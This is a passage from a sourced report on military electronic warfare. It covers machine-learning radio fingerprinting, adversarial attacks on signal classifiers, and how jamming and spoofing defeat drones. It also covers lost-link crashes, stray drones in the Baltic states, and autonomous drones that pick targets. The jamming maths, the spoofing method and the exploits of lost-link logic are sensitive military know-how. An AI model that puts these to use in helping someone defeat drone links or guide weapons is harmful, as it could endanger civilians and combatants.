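$$r = G\big(H(T_i(x))\big) + w$$

Here $x$ is the intended waveform, $T_i$ the flaws of transmitter $i$, $H$ the effect of the radio path, $G$ the flaws of the receiver and $w$ the noise. The fingerprint is $T_i$, but the network's only input is the received signal $r$. If the path and the receiver stay the same throughout training, the network can score well by learning the combined effect of $T_i$, $H$ and $G$. If the path or the receiver then changes, the pattern it learned may disappear.

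In an earlier experiment cited by He and colleagues, the training and test signals came from different surroundings. *CrossRF* (2025) cites one in which only the frequency channel changed. Its score is a correlation coefficient, where 1 means perfect identification and 0 means guessing. *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (2026) compares accuracy at several real locations. *Tracking UWB Devices Through Radio Frequency Fingerprinting Is Possible* (2025) tests short-range ultra-wideband radio devices, first in fixed positions and then on another day, at another distance and in another place.

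| What changed | Source | Better conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Experiment cited by He and colleagues | 85% | 9% |
| Frequency channel | Experiment cited in *CrossRF* | Correlation above 0.9 | Correlation below 0.05 |
| Location, with a weaker signal | *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* | 91.1% | 66.3% |
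| Day, distance and place | *Tracking UWB Devices Through Radio Frequency Fingerprinting Is Possible* | Nearly perfect | Almost twice as good as guessing |

The fall from 91.1% to 66.3% probably has a different cause from the fall to 9%. The study of several locations attributes its fall to noise, and its network made almost no mistakes when the signal-to-noise ratio was above 30 dB. Moving the receiver closer to the transmitter would fix that problem, but it would not help a network that had learned the reflections of one particular room.

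He and colleagues also cite a finding that a small change in the receiver's hardware can reduce accuracy by about 20%. An air force would want to train a network once and install it in every aircraft, but each aircraft has its own receiver.

Time alone can also make fingerprinting fail. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) describes a network that failed completely on signals from a different day, although the radio conditions were similar. By contrast, *MobRFFI* (2025) found that the fingerprints of Wi-Fi devices varied by no more than 3% over 171 rounds of measurement. The study calls this single-day stability, though 171 rounds at 20-minute intervals would take 57 hours. It also says that fingerprints may degrade a lot over days or weeks. If so, a patrol aircraft might follow one ship's radar through an afternoon but fail to recognise it the next month.

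It isn't clear how well any of this carries over to military radars. Nearly all the measurements come from Wi-Fi devices, drones and other cheap radios. Wong and colleagues note that better hardware has fewer flaws, so military transmitters are often harder to fingerprint than cheap ones. They add that what a network learns through one high-quality receiver transfers more easily to another, which would help military users.

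The BladeSEI dataset now makes a test on radar-like pulses possible. White and colleagues recorded 12 radios through four receiver channels with different combinations of antennas and amplifiers. They repeated the session the next day and again after heating the radios on a 70 °C hot plate. Their published scores come from a single channel and session, and they left the comparison between sessions to later work.

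### What reduces the loss

He and colleagues try to remove the distortion caused by the radio path before the signal reaches the network. Neighbouring frequencies travel along nearly the same path and are distorted in nearly the same way, so dividing one by the other cancels most of the distortion. For example, if a transmitter's flaws give two neighbouring frequencies strengths of 8 and 4, and a reflection halves both, the receiver measures 4 and 2, but the ratio is still 2.

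One way to handle a change of receiver is to record the same transmitter on both the old and new receivers, then train a small network to convert the new receiver's output into what the old one would have produced. The fingerprinting network stays unchanged. This suits an armed force, which could calibrate each aircraft in a workshop with its own test transmitter, without new recordings of enemy radars.

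The combined method identified more than 90% of signals correctly at 24 dB when both the path and the receiver were changed. But the 12 transmitters and three receivers were simulated, so this remedy for the gap between simulation and reality has been tested only in simulation. It also cancels the path's effects using repeated symbols that every Wi-Fi transmission contains, which a hostile radar might not send.

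Another approach is to train the network on several receivers and push it to ignore whatever differs between them. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) tested this on recorded signals from a receiver the network had not trained on. On the second day, accuracy was 60.4% with ordinary training and 68.2% with the new method, which still got nearly a third of the identifications wrong.

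Adapting the network with a few signals from the new receiver works better, at least across days. In *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation*, accuracy on known devices was 81.3% on a different day and 81.5% on the same day when half of a small set of extra signals had labels. With fewer labelled signals, accuracy was 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points lower on the different day. For some pairs of receivers, the system still accepted many unknown devices as known ones. The method also needs labelled signals from the new receiver, and labelled signals from an opponent's transmitters are scarce.

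*TrustAgent-RFF* (2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and estimates whether each of the classifier's answers is reliable. This does not recover any accuracy, but a crew that knows which identifications to distrust can wait for more pulses before acting.

### Small disturbances made to mislead

The changes described so far are accidental, but an opponent can also design a disturbance, called an adversarial example, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Such a disturbance can be far weaker than ordinary jamming because it shifts every sample in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.

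Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 1,000 samples by +1 or −1, adds up the results, and labels the signal a frequency sweep if the total is above zero. A genuine sweep, with samples of size around 1, gives a total of 40. An attacker who knows the signs changes each sample by only 0.05, always in the direction that lowers the total. The total falls by $1{,}000 \times 0.05 = 50$ to −10, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and would typically move the total by about 1.6. The noise would need about 1,000 times as much power to move the total by 50.

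Real networks are more complicated, but the same calculation works approximately for small changes. The fast gradient sign method, one of the attacks covered by *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025), computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

where $x$ is the signal, $L$ the classifier's error and $\varepsilon$ the size of the change. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which each sample should move to increase the error. Stronger versions repeat the step many times. Another attack looks for one disturbance that works on almost any signal, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance what the target will receive.

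*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* proposes a defence that trains a modulation classifier on attacked signals and then adapts it to new conditions. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) instead tries to remove the disturbance before the signal reaches the modulation classifier. Success against known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will work against an opponent who studies it and designs a new attack.

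The attack is also harder over the air than in a computer. An experimenter can add the disturbance directly to each sample of a stored signal, but a real attacker has to transmit it, and the radio path and the receiver distort it. The attacker also may not know which network the receiver uses. These obstacles make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't remove the danger. *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving* lists robustness to such attacks among the conditions for reliable use and calls for more work on it.

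### Computing power on a vehicle

A network that runs well in a laboratory may be too slow on an aircraft, where the computer shares limited space, electrical power and cooling with other equipment. Agnihotri and Kaur's system sorted about 7,600 new pulses a second on a single graphics processor. At that rate, it would take about two minutes to sort the almost one million pulses in ten seconds of the Turing dataset's denser signals.

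Attention makes the problem worse because it compares every pulse with every other, so doubling the number of pulses quadruples the work. Gunn and colleagues consider this a serious limit for small computers in the field. Comparing all 960,000 pulses at once would take about 920 billion comparisons. Splitting the stream into windows of 256 pulses reduces that to about 250 million, but the system then has to match the groups it finds in one window with those in the next.

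Engineers can shrink a trained network, store its weights with fewer digits, run it on specialised chips, or do the heaviest computation on the ground. The Structure-First Adaptation method uses extra components to adapt to a new receiver, but only during training, so the aircraft would carry just the ordinary classifier. A sorting or fingerprinting system that must adapt during the flight could not leave that work on the ground.

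### What have armed forces fielded?

There is much less public evidence of field use than published research, and its quality varies. An official statement that a unit operates a system is fairly strong evidence. A contract shows only that a government paid for work, and a company announcement usually covers successes the company wanted to publicise. Armed forces also have good reason to stay quiet, because an opponent who learns what a classifier relies on can change its signals. They may therefore have capabilities for which there is no public evidence.

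Wong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that machine-learning modulation recognition was already in real products, and considered it one of the most mature applications. A commercial product still needs much more work and testing before it can be used as a military system.

DARPA has done much to shape the field. It coined the term "radio frequency machine learning", according to *An Analysis of RF Transfer Learning Behavior Using Synthetic Data* (2022). Its Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems programme, announced in 2017, aimed to replace features designed by experts with features learned from raw signals. The programme also covered deciding which signals deserve attention, adjusting the receiver automatically and designing new waveforms. Radio fingerprinting was one of its main applications. Public accounts describe these aims and the resulting research, but not an operational receiver that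 came out of it.

For the United States, the strongest public evidence still comes from BLADE, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures and the Growler. It consists of DARPA's statement that BLADE is complete, a contract for further tests, a company's announcement of its own flight tests and a target date reported in the trade press. None of this establishes that a front-line squadron now uses machine learning to identify or jam radars.

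The British evidence is mostly about research. Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory, helped fund and write the RadarML and BladeSEI work, and Leonardo, a defence electronics company, helped design the Turing dataset. This shows official and commercial interest, but not what British aircraft or ships carry.

Chinese publications show a similar military interest. One co-author of He and colleagues' paper belongs to a People's Liberation Army unit, and the paper lists intelligence on an adversary's equipment among the uses of fingerprinting. The state-owned group behind the pulse-sorting competition is also a major supplier of military electronics. But He and colleagues' experiments simulated Wi-Fi, so they are weak evidence of how well fingerprinting works on equipment in service.

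Russian media say Bylina, an automated command system for electronic warfare brigades, uses artificial intelligence to identify targets and assign jammers to them. Without published tests, outsiders can't tell whether it uses a trained network or rules that engineers wrote.

Public reports of artificial intelligence in the war in Ukraine mostly concern drones that steer by camera. These drones apply machine learning to images, so they provide little evidence about whether a classifier trained on simulated radio signals works at the front.

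## What happens to a remotely controlled weapon when its signals are jammed?

Jammed drones turn around, crash or come down in the wrong country, so the effects of jamming are easier to observe than the workings of a jammer. The problem is older than the war in Ukraine. In *The Vulnerabilities of Unmanned Aircraft System Common Data Links to Electronic Attack*, a thesis at the US Army's staff college, Yochim (2010) warned that the drones of the time depended on uninterrupted communications. Yochim argued that an opponent could exploit this dependence, which had contributed to an accident rate 100 times that of crewed aircraft.

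### Three signals, three receivers

A typical small attack drone relies on three radio signals. The operator sends it commands, its camera sends video back, and it finds its position by satellite navigation.

Jamming acts on the receiver, and the transmitter can keep sending. *Exposing UAS Vulnerabilities via Electronic Warfare (EW)*, a textbook chapter on drones from Kansas State University Libraries, calls this the cardinal rule of jamming. The command and navigation receivers are on the drone, but the video receiver is beside the operator, possibly many kilometres away, so one signal can fail while the others still work.

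| Signal | Receiver | What the drone loses | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | On the drone | Steering, and any order to attack, turn away or abort | The ability to change what the drone does |
| Video | With the operator | Nothing directly, since commands still arrive | Sight of the target and of anyone near it |
| Satellite navigation | On the drone | Its position, and so its means of following a route or returning to a set point | A reliable position on the map |

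If only the video fails, the operator can still order the drone to turn away but can't see whether there is a reason to. If only the commands fail, the operator may watch the drone approach the wrong target and be unable to stop it.

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, an army officer writes that all but a few drones need a person for flight control, camera work, navigation and terminal guidance. Most of that work depends on radio links between the drone and its operator. A long-range drone that flies a stored route to fixed coordinates depends mainly on satellite navigation. Defenders therefore need different jammers for different drones. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov describes two "domes" of jamming over Kyiv, one against satellite navigation and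 one against radio control. Russian drones with onboard guidance, which need neither signal, still hit the city.

### Why the control link fails near the target

Whether a drone can pick out its operator's commands depends largely on how strong the jamming is compared with the control signal when both reach the drone. If the drone's antenna is equally sensitive in all directions, as many small drones' antennas are, the ratio in free space is

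$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2$$

where $J$ and $S$ are the strengths of the jamming and the control signal at the drone, $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the transmitted powers, and $d_J$ and $d_S$ are the drone's distances from the jammer and the operator.

Suppose the operator and the jammer are 10 kilometres apart and transmit with equal power, and the drone flies straight from the operator towards the jammer. The last column of the table is for moderately rough ground, where the ratio grows with the fourth power of the distances instead of the square. This rule comes from a 1992 US Army manual and is reproduced in the Kansas chapter.

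| Distance from operator | Distance from jammer | Jamming relative to control signal, free space | The same over moderately rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 8 km | 1/16 (−12 dB) | 1/256 (−24 dB) |
| 5 km | 5 km | Equal (0 dB) | Equal (0 dB) |
| 8 km | 2 km | 16 times (12 dB) | 256 times (24 dB) |
| 9 km | 1 km | 81 times (19 dB) | 6,561 times (38 dB) |
| 9.5 km | 0.5 km | 361 times (26 dB) | About 130,000 times (51 dB) |

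Jammers are usually placed near whatever they protect, so the control link is weakest as the weapon nears its target, when the operator most needs it. Turning up the operator's transmitter helps very little. If the operator and an equally powerful jammer are 10 kilometres apart, the operator would need 81 times as much power just to match the jamming in free space when the weapon is 9 kilometres away. A jammer with 100 times the operator's power would match the control signal when the weapon was only 0.9 kilometres from the operator.

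A ratio above 1 doesn't always break the link, because some radios can recover a signal weaker than the jamming. One method spreads the signal over a much wider band using a code that the receiver also knows. Spreading it over 100 times its original bandwidth gives the receiver an advantage of roughly 20 dB over a jammer that lacks the code. In the free-space example, that would roughly offset the jamming at 9 kilometres but not at 9.5. According to the Kansas chapter, the two ends must keep their codes synchronised, and the equipment may cost too much for small drones.

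Jamming affects the video link differently because the video receiver stays with the operator. Suppose the drone is 9 kilometres from the operator and the jammer is 1 kilometre beyond it. If all the transmitters have equal power, the jamming is 81 times as strong as the commands when it reaches the drone, but only 81% as strong as the video when it reaches the operator. The video may still break up, because it carries much more data than the commands and needs a cleaner signal. But a jammer used mainly to cut off the operator's video would work better near the operator.

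#### Flying low

The free-space figures assume a clear line between the operator's antenna and the drone. A drone that dives at a vehicle loses that line in the last seconds of its flight. If the operator's antenna is 5 metres high, the drone is 9 kilometres away, and a row of 15-metre trees stands halfway between them, the line clears the trees only while the drone is above 25 metres (slightly more allowing for the curve of the Earth). Radio waves bend a little around obstacles, so below that height the control signal fades before it disappears. The jammer beside the target has no trees in its way, and its signal keeps getting stronger as the drone approaches.

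An operator may therefore lose a drone at low altitude without any jamming. To the operator, this can look the same as jamming, because in both cases the picture breaks up and the drone stops responding.

### Losing position, or getting a false one

Satellite navigation is much easier to jam than a control link because the satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away. A jammer 20 kilometres from the drone, with the same effective power as a satellite, would produce a signal a million times (60 dB) as strong as the satellite's at the drone's receiver.

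Without satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position from a compass and motion sensors, but the error grows with time, and wind makes it worse. If a drone only holds its compass heading, a crosswind of 30 kilometres an hour carries it 30 kilometres sideways in an hour. Nothing on board corrects the drift, and on a long mission there may be no operator watching.

Spoofing can push a drone off course while its instruments show it on course. Suppose a drone is flying due north along a stored route, and false signals place it 5 kilometres east of its true position. Its software steers west until the calculated position is back on the route, which leaves the drone 5 kilometres west of the route. By changing the false offset gradually, a spoofer could in principle lead the drone a long way off course without a sudden jump in position that would reveal the deception.

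### What the drone does when the link is gone

When a remotely controlled vehicle stops exchanging signals with its operator, engineers call it a lost link. Designers have to decide beforehand what the vehicle will do when this happens. The usual choices are to continue, hover, return or land, and an opponent who learns which one a drone uses can plan for it.

A drone set to continue its mission when jammed follows its last instructions or its stored route. Jamming the commands then does little to protect the target, so the opponent has to divert the drone by interfering with its navigation or shoot it down. But the operator also can't call off the attack if a bus stops beside the target.

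Hovering keeps the drone close to where the link failed, in case the link returns. The drone uses up its battery while it waits, and a motionless drone is easy to shoot at. If the opponent also jams satellite navigation, a drone with no other way to measure its movement drifts with the wind instead of holding its position.

When jammed, some drones turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. The Ukrainian electronic warfare officer "Secret" told The Kyiv Independent that his units exploit this by jamming a drone until it turns back, then stopping so that the link recovers and it comes forward again. By repeating this, they can hold the drone over the same area until it runs out of fuel. A drone that returns all the way to its launch point may also lead anyone following it to the operator, and one whose navigation has been spoofed may return to the wrong place.

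Landing limits the danger to people elsewhere, at least over open ground, but the enemy may capture the drone. The Kansas chapter describes a commercial anti-drone gun that blocks the controller's signal to consumer drones, making them fly home or land, after which the gun's user can recover them intact. An armed force that captures a working drone can study its radio and software.

Large military aircraft may have a fifth option, to destroy themselves. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) describes a US Predator near Balad in Iraq that lost all communications after an electrical failure. Its program shut down the engine and put the aircraft into an unrecoverable spin. Nobody on the ground was hurt. A deliberate crash is sensible over empty land but would be terrible over a town, and a program that detects only the loss of the link can't take into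 account what is below.

#### False commands

An opponent can try to use the link instead of breaking it. For a time, Secret's unit sent Russian drones a command to reconnect to their operators. A drone would disconnect from its original controller, fail to connect to a new one and fall to the ground.

This works only if the drone accepts commands without properly checking who sent them. If each command carried a cryptographic proof of its origin, the drone could reject the false ones, although jamming could still block the real ones. Such methods also don't work for long. Secret said that when Russian engineers change a drone's programming or hardware, his unit may be unable to bring it down the next day. Both sides have also moved their video to higher frequencies, some beyond the range of his equipment.

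His account of his own unit's success gives no count of attempts or failures, and nobody outside the unit has confirmed the details. He did show the newspaper maps of Russian flight paths from before and after his unit set up its equipment, and in the later maps the drones flew around the unit's position. Such a detour also protects targets beyond that position, because the longer route leaves the drones less fuel to reach them.

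### When the link comes back at the wrong moment

Regaining the control link can be as dangerous as losing it. In August 2023 an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, crashed at Kanoya air base in Japan. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes the crash almost second by second.

The Reaper touched down normally, and the pilot set the throttle to idle. Three seconds later the command link failed. The aircraft's lost-link program applied full power and made it take off again to get clear of the ground and people, as designed for that speed. Six seconds after take-off the link returned, and control passed automatically back to the pilot. The throttle lever was still at idle, so the engine dropped to idle. Four seconds later the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The pilot then pushed the throttle forward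 but also pulled the nose up steeply, which deepened the stall, and the Reaper hit the runway.

The investigators blamed the lost link and the crew's failure to follow the go-around procedure. Crews were supposed to either match their controls to the aircraft's automatic settings or switch off the ground transmitter, so that they would not regain control too early if the link recovered. The crew knew that the aircraft was going around, but not that its lost-link program had taken over. They also knew of earlier data link trouble at the base, where technicians had twice replaced an antenna.

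Nobody jammed this aircraft, but on-and-off jamming causes the same kind of interruption, and a crew under attack might have less time to notice that their controls no longer match what the aircraft is doing. Designers could reduce the risk by having the program keep control until a person deliberately takes it back. Operators would then regain control more slowly after every brief interruption, including when a quick order to abort matters most.

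### The Reaper that the US Air Force shot down

On 13 September 2009 an American crew lost control of a Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* reported only that the aircraft had stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghan airspace, and that a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down.

Documents that WikiLeaks released the next year contained a fuller account. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, which summarises a New York Times report on them, the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan. Its controllers in the United States repeatedly tried and failed to regain contact. An F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield destroyed the Reaper's engine with a Sidewinder missile. At the last minute a controller got the link back and steered the Reaper into a remote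 mountainside.

The order to shoot down an out-of-control Reaper drone over northern Afghanistan came only after the Air Force had exhausted every option for restoring control, spokesman Frank Hartnett told Smithsonian magazine (*Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*). It was the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone. Hartnett declined to speculate about the cause (Harwood, *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*), and neither article suggests hostile jamming.

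So the case is weak evidence about electronic warfare but good evidence about what can happen when a drone loses its control link. Whatever the aircraft's program was meant to do, it left an armed drone flying towards another country. The only remaining way to stop it was with a crewed armed aircraft, and one happened to be close enough.

Sometimes the owner never finds out what went wrong. U.S. Air Force investigators could not establish why a Predator lost its link on 4 September 2017 and never regained it. They had access to the crew and the ground equipment, but had not found the wreckage when they finished. Investigators who find a foreign drone have much less evidence to work with.

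### Drones that crossed into NATO countries

In 2025 and 2026, Ukrainian long-range drones aimed at Russia repeatedly came down in Finland and the Baltic states. Many of them were part of attacks on Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. Russia jams satellite navigation to protect the ports, and officials have often blamed the jamming for sending the drones off course.

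The clearest official finding comes from Finland, where four drones carrying explosives were found in March and April 2026. In September, police and border guards concluded that the drones had not been aimed at Finland but had been thrown off course by strong satellite navigation jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, together with the weather (Reuters, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*). The chief of Finnish military intelligence had described the same mechanism in Daily Sabah's *Finland warns of rising risk of drones drifting from Ukraine war*.

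Estonia's findings are less definite. ERR News' *Crashed drone in Tartu County* reports on a drone that exploded in a field in August 2025, the first foreign drone found in the country. Investigators concluded that it was Ukrainian and had probably flown in a straight line from Russia through Latvia. They could not establish its full route or who was responsible for its arrival, because they would have needed legal help from Russia.

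At 3:43 on the morning of 25 March 2026, during a Ukrainian attack on the port of Ust-Luga, a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometres away. In ERR News' *EDF commander*, the head of Estonia's armed forces said that Russian electronic warfare had probably been partly effective that night. The director of the security service confirmed that the drone was Ukrainian, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). But ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident* reports that prosecutors closed the case because the explosion had left too little to determine the drone's origin. The commander and the security chief may well have been right, but investigators could not confirm their first-day statements, and most of the other cases rest on statements of the same kind.

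Two other incidents happened in the same 48 hours or so. A drone came down in southern Lithuania after flying over Belarus, and another exploded in south-eastern Latvia about ten minutes after radar first detected it. A Latvian commander said it had "most likely veered off course or was affected by electromagnetic warfare measures", so the cause may have been an ordinary navigation error.

Military Times notes that some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory. Over that distance, an uncorrected heading error of one degree puts a drone about 17 kilometres off course. An error of three degrees puts it 52 kilometres off, which is more than the distance from Ust-Luga to Auvere. Jamming can therefore send a drone into Estonia just by stopping it from correcting errors it would have made anyway.

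#### Did Russia send them there on purpose?

Ukrainian drones entered Latvia in May 2026, and one crashed at an empty fuel depot. A Ukrainian official told Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, that Russia was spoofing the drones to divert them. In *Сибига раскрыл причину инцидента с украинскими дронами в Латвии*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Ukraine's foreign minister said an investigation had proved that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately turned the drones away from targets in Russia.

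That wording is narrower than it sounds. An oil port's defences are there to turn drones away, and a defender can do that without caring where the drones go next. Deliberately sending a drone to Latvia would be a different and harder act. Jamming alone can't do it, because a jammed drone just loses track of its position. Russia would have to feed the drone a controlled series of false positions, and even evidence of spoofing would not prove that Russia had chosen the landing place.

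A drone's flight log, if one survived, could help distinguish jamming from spoofing. Missing positions followed by drift would suggest jamming, while smooth but false positions would suggest spoofing. No government has published such a log. The Estonian investigations found no sign that anyone had aimed the drones at Estonia, although at Auvere the evidence was too poor to rule much out. Ukraine also has a reason to prefer the explanation that the drones were deliberately redirected, since it shifts blame away from Ukraine for damage to its allies. The best-supported explanation so far is a combination of defensive interference, long flights and wind. Deliberate redirection is possible but unproven.

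#### Attempts to stop them

Political damage has followed, whatever Russia intended. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* describes how the Latvian incident exposed disputes within the governing coalition and ended with the prime minister announcing her resignation on 14 May. Five days later, a NATO fighter shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia for the first time.

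Fighter jets shot down another drone over eastern Latvia in August. Gulf News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace* quotes the Latvian defence ministry blaming the drone's arrival on Russian "electromagnetic warfare". Reuters' *Drone briefly violates Latvian airspace, Latvian armed forces say* (2026) reports a further incursion on 27 November by a drone that Latvia had not identified.

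Shooting down a stray drone can be harder than it was in the Reaper case. The Baltic states' air defences did not intercept any of the three drones of March 2026, and Estonia's commander said that his forces could not fire near the border if there was any risk of the effects reaching Russian territory.

ABC Color's *Drones se adentran en el espacio aéreo báltico y obligan al despegue* (2026) reports that on 11 November a drone entered Lithuania from Belarus, crossed briefly into Poland and came back. Lithuania's chief of defence considered it reasonable to assume that the drone had been part of a Ukrainian attack on Ust-Luga and that countermeasures had diverted it. It passed close to the city of Kaunas, where NATO pilots could not fire because of the danger to people below. They fired twice elsewhere and missed, and one of their missiles fell near the town of Biržai.

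## Does jamming push armed forces towards autonomous weapons?

When someone jams a drone that can finish its mission without outside signals, it doesn't turn back or drift into another country, and losing the pilot's signal in the last few seconds doesn't stop it. Many engineers and soldiers therefore expect jamming to push weapons towards autonomy, and some expect it to remove people from the decision to attack.

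The argument is that jamming makes remote control unreliable, weapons that need no link work better where there is jamming, and armed forces adopt what works, so people will lose control of weapons. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to satellite navigation, published a blunt version in *More GNSS Jamming = More AI controlled weapons faster* (2026). It reproduces a LinkedIn post about the Chernika-2, a drone that compares the ground with satellite maps stored on board and keeps flying when a jammer blocks its GPS. The writer of the post concludes that successful jamming speeds up the development of weapons with no human in the loop.

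### DARPA's CODE programme

American planners were thinking this way before 2022. In 2018 the journalist Kelsey Atherton, writing for the defence publication C4ISRNET, described American drone warfare as the product of unusually easy conditions, with no hostile aircraft and no radio interference. Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, expected future opponents to jam effectively and thought that getting data back from the machines would be an enormous challenge.

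DARPA responded with CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a programme to write software that would let a group of drones work together where remote control was impossible. According to Paul Scharre, who wrote a well-known book on autonomous weapons, the technical specifications required developers to assume a link of no more than 50 kilobits a second back to the human commander. He compared this to a 1990s dial-up modem and estimated that it might carry a snapshot every other second.

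At that rate each snapshot could take up about 12 kilobytes, enough for a small, blurry picture. If ten drones shared the link, each could send one picture every 20 seconds, and a truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour would cover 200 metres between pictures. Nobody can fly a drone with pictures that infrequent, but a commander could still follow roughly what the group was doing and send short orders, so the person's job would change from pilot to supervisor. The programme planned for a low-bandwidth link, which may be enough for a person to approve or forbid an attack.

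### What "AI drone" can mean

News reports use "AI drone" for at least three abilities, and jamming creates a different need for each.

| Ability | What people decide | How common by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating without satellites | The target, and usually the route | In use on both sides |
| Steering to a target a person has chosen (target lock) | The target, shortly before the final approach | Widespread on both sides and growing quickly |
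| Choosing the target | The area, and the kinds of object to attack | Rare: one well-documented fatal attack, one unverified battlefield test, several trials |
| Choosing targets as a coordinated swarm | Possibly only the area | Trials that still need a person's approval |

#### Navigating without satellites

The drone carries pictures of the ground along its route. Its camera photographs the ground, and software slides the photograph over the stored pictures until it finds the best match, which gives the drone's position. If the drone corrects its course every five kilometres, a one-degree heading error takes it at most about 90 metres off course, however long the flight. Darkness, snow or open water can make a match hard to find.

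The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency has found such a system, called Susanin, on a recent version of the Geran-4. Geran is the Russian name for a family of attack drones that began as copies of the Iranian Shahed. Ukraine has the same ability. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, Irina Terekh of the drone maker Fire Point said her company compares camera images with a map for the final correction. She doubted that this changed much about how people use drones.

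Navigating by stored maps instead of satellites also changes little about human control. Cruise missiles have done this since the 1980s, and a person still picks their targets.

#### Steering to a target that a person has chosen

In target lock, a pilot sees a truck on the video, marks it and hands control to the software. The software finds the truck in each new frame, measures how far it has moved from the centre of the picture, and steers the drone to bring it back to the centre. The drone can then reach the truck even if jamming cuts off its video link, its commands and its satellite signal.

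In HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, calls a drone's ability to continue to its target by itself quite useful, since operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. Ukraine said that some of the drones in its Spiderweb operation of June 2025 carried on by themselves after losing contact. Manufacturers now sell the function as an add-on, such as the TFL-1 module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which fits several kinds of drone. Interceptors used against Shaheds have it too. According to RBC-Ukraine, it helps them cope with bad weather and human error as well as jamming.

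Some Russian Geran drones steer by camera towards a target a pilot has selected, even if jamming then cuts the link. A radio specialist from Ukrainian military intelligence compared the recognition software to a street camera that can detect a person. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia can already launch hundreds of these drones in one night.

#### Choosing the target

The main documented case happened in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a small, cheap Russian drone shaped like a model aeroplane, dived towards a petrol station, hit a wall next to it and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

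Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation. Ukrainian specialists found that drones of this type had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. The drones carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The one in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the specialists could see its code and stored images of the terrain. They said the code showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. They believe that an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and that the drone picked its own final target there, probably propane tanks.

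The missing antennas prove little by themselves, because a drone on a stored route doesn't need one, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI* points out. The code is much better evidence, but everyone who examined it was Ukrainian. The reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said that if the findings were confirmed, it would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian drone. The headlines *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) both left out her condition.

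"Fully autonomous" may also be too strong. The published evidence doesn't show whether the drone could attack only at that petrol station or would have dived at any propane tank it recognised, wherever a navigation error had taken it. In the first case, it was choosing an aim point on a target that a person had selected, and a lawyer could call it semi-autonomous under the American definition. In the second, it was choosing targets.

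It is also unclear how often Russia does this. Three days before the attack, Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said Russia had begun mass use of the autonomous Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, according to DSnews. In October, Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, told LB.ua that it was probably still hard to speak of mass use, but said he didn't have the full picture. On 2 December, Beskrestnov said that because jamming blocked the other methods, Russia was now hitting Kyiv "practically 'at random'" with Shaheds that relied on autonomous guidance (UNITED24 Media). Attacks on the city that day killed at least nine people. "Autonomous guidance" could mean any of the three abilities, and drones that strike at random may have done little more than navigate by map.

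A case from Ukraine rests on weaker evidence. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who founded the drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist in 2026 about a test near Bakhmut roughly two years earlier. As Glavcom retells it, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their software recognised. Nobody had a video feed or could intervene. Ordinary drones later found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Kokhanovskyi did not take part in the test, there is no recording, and something else could have done the damage so close to the front.

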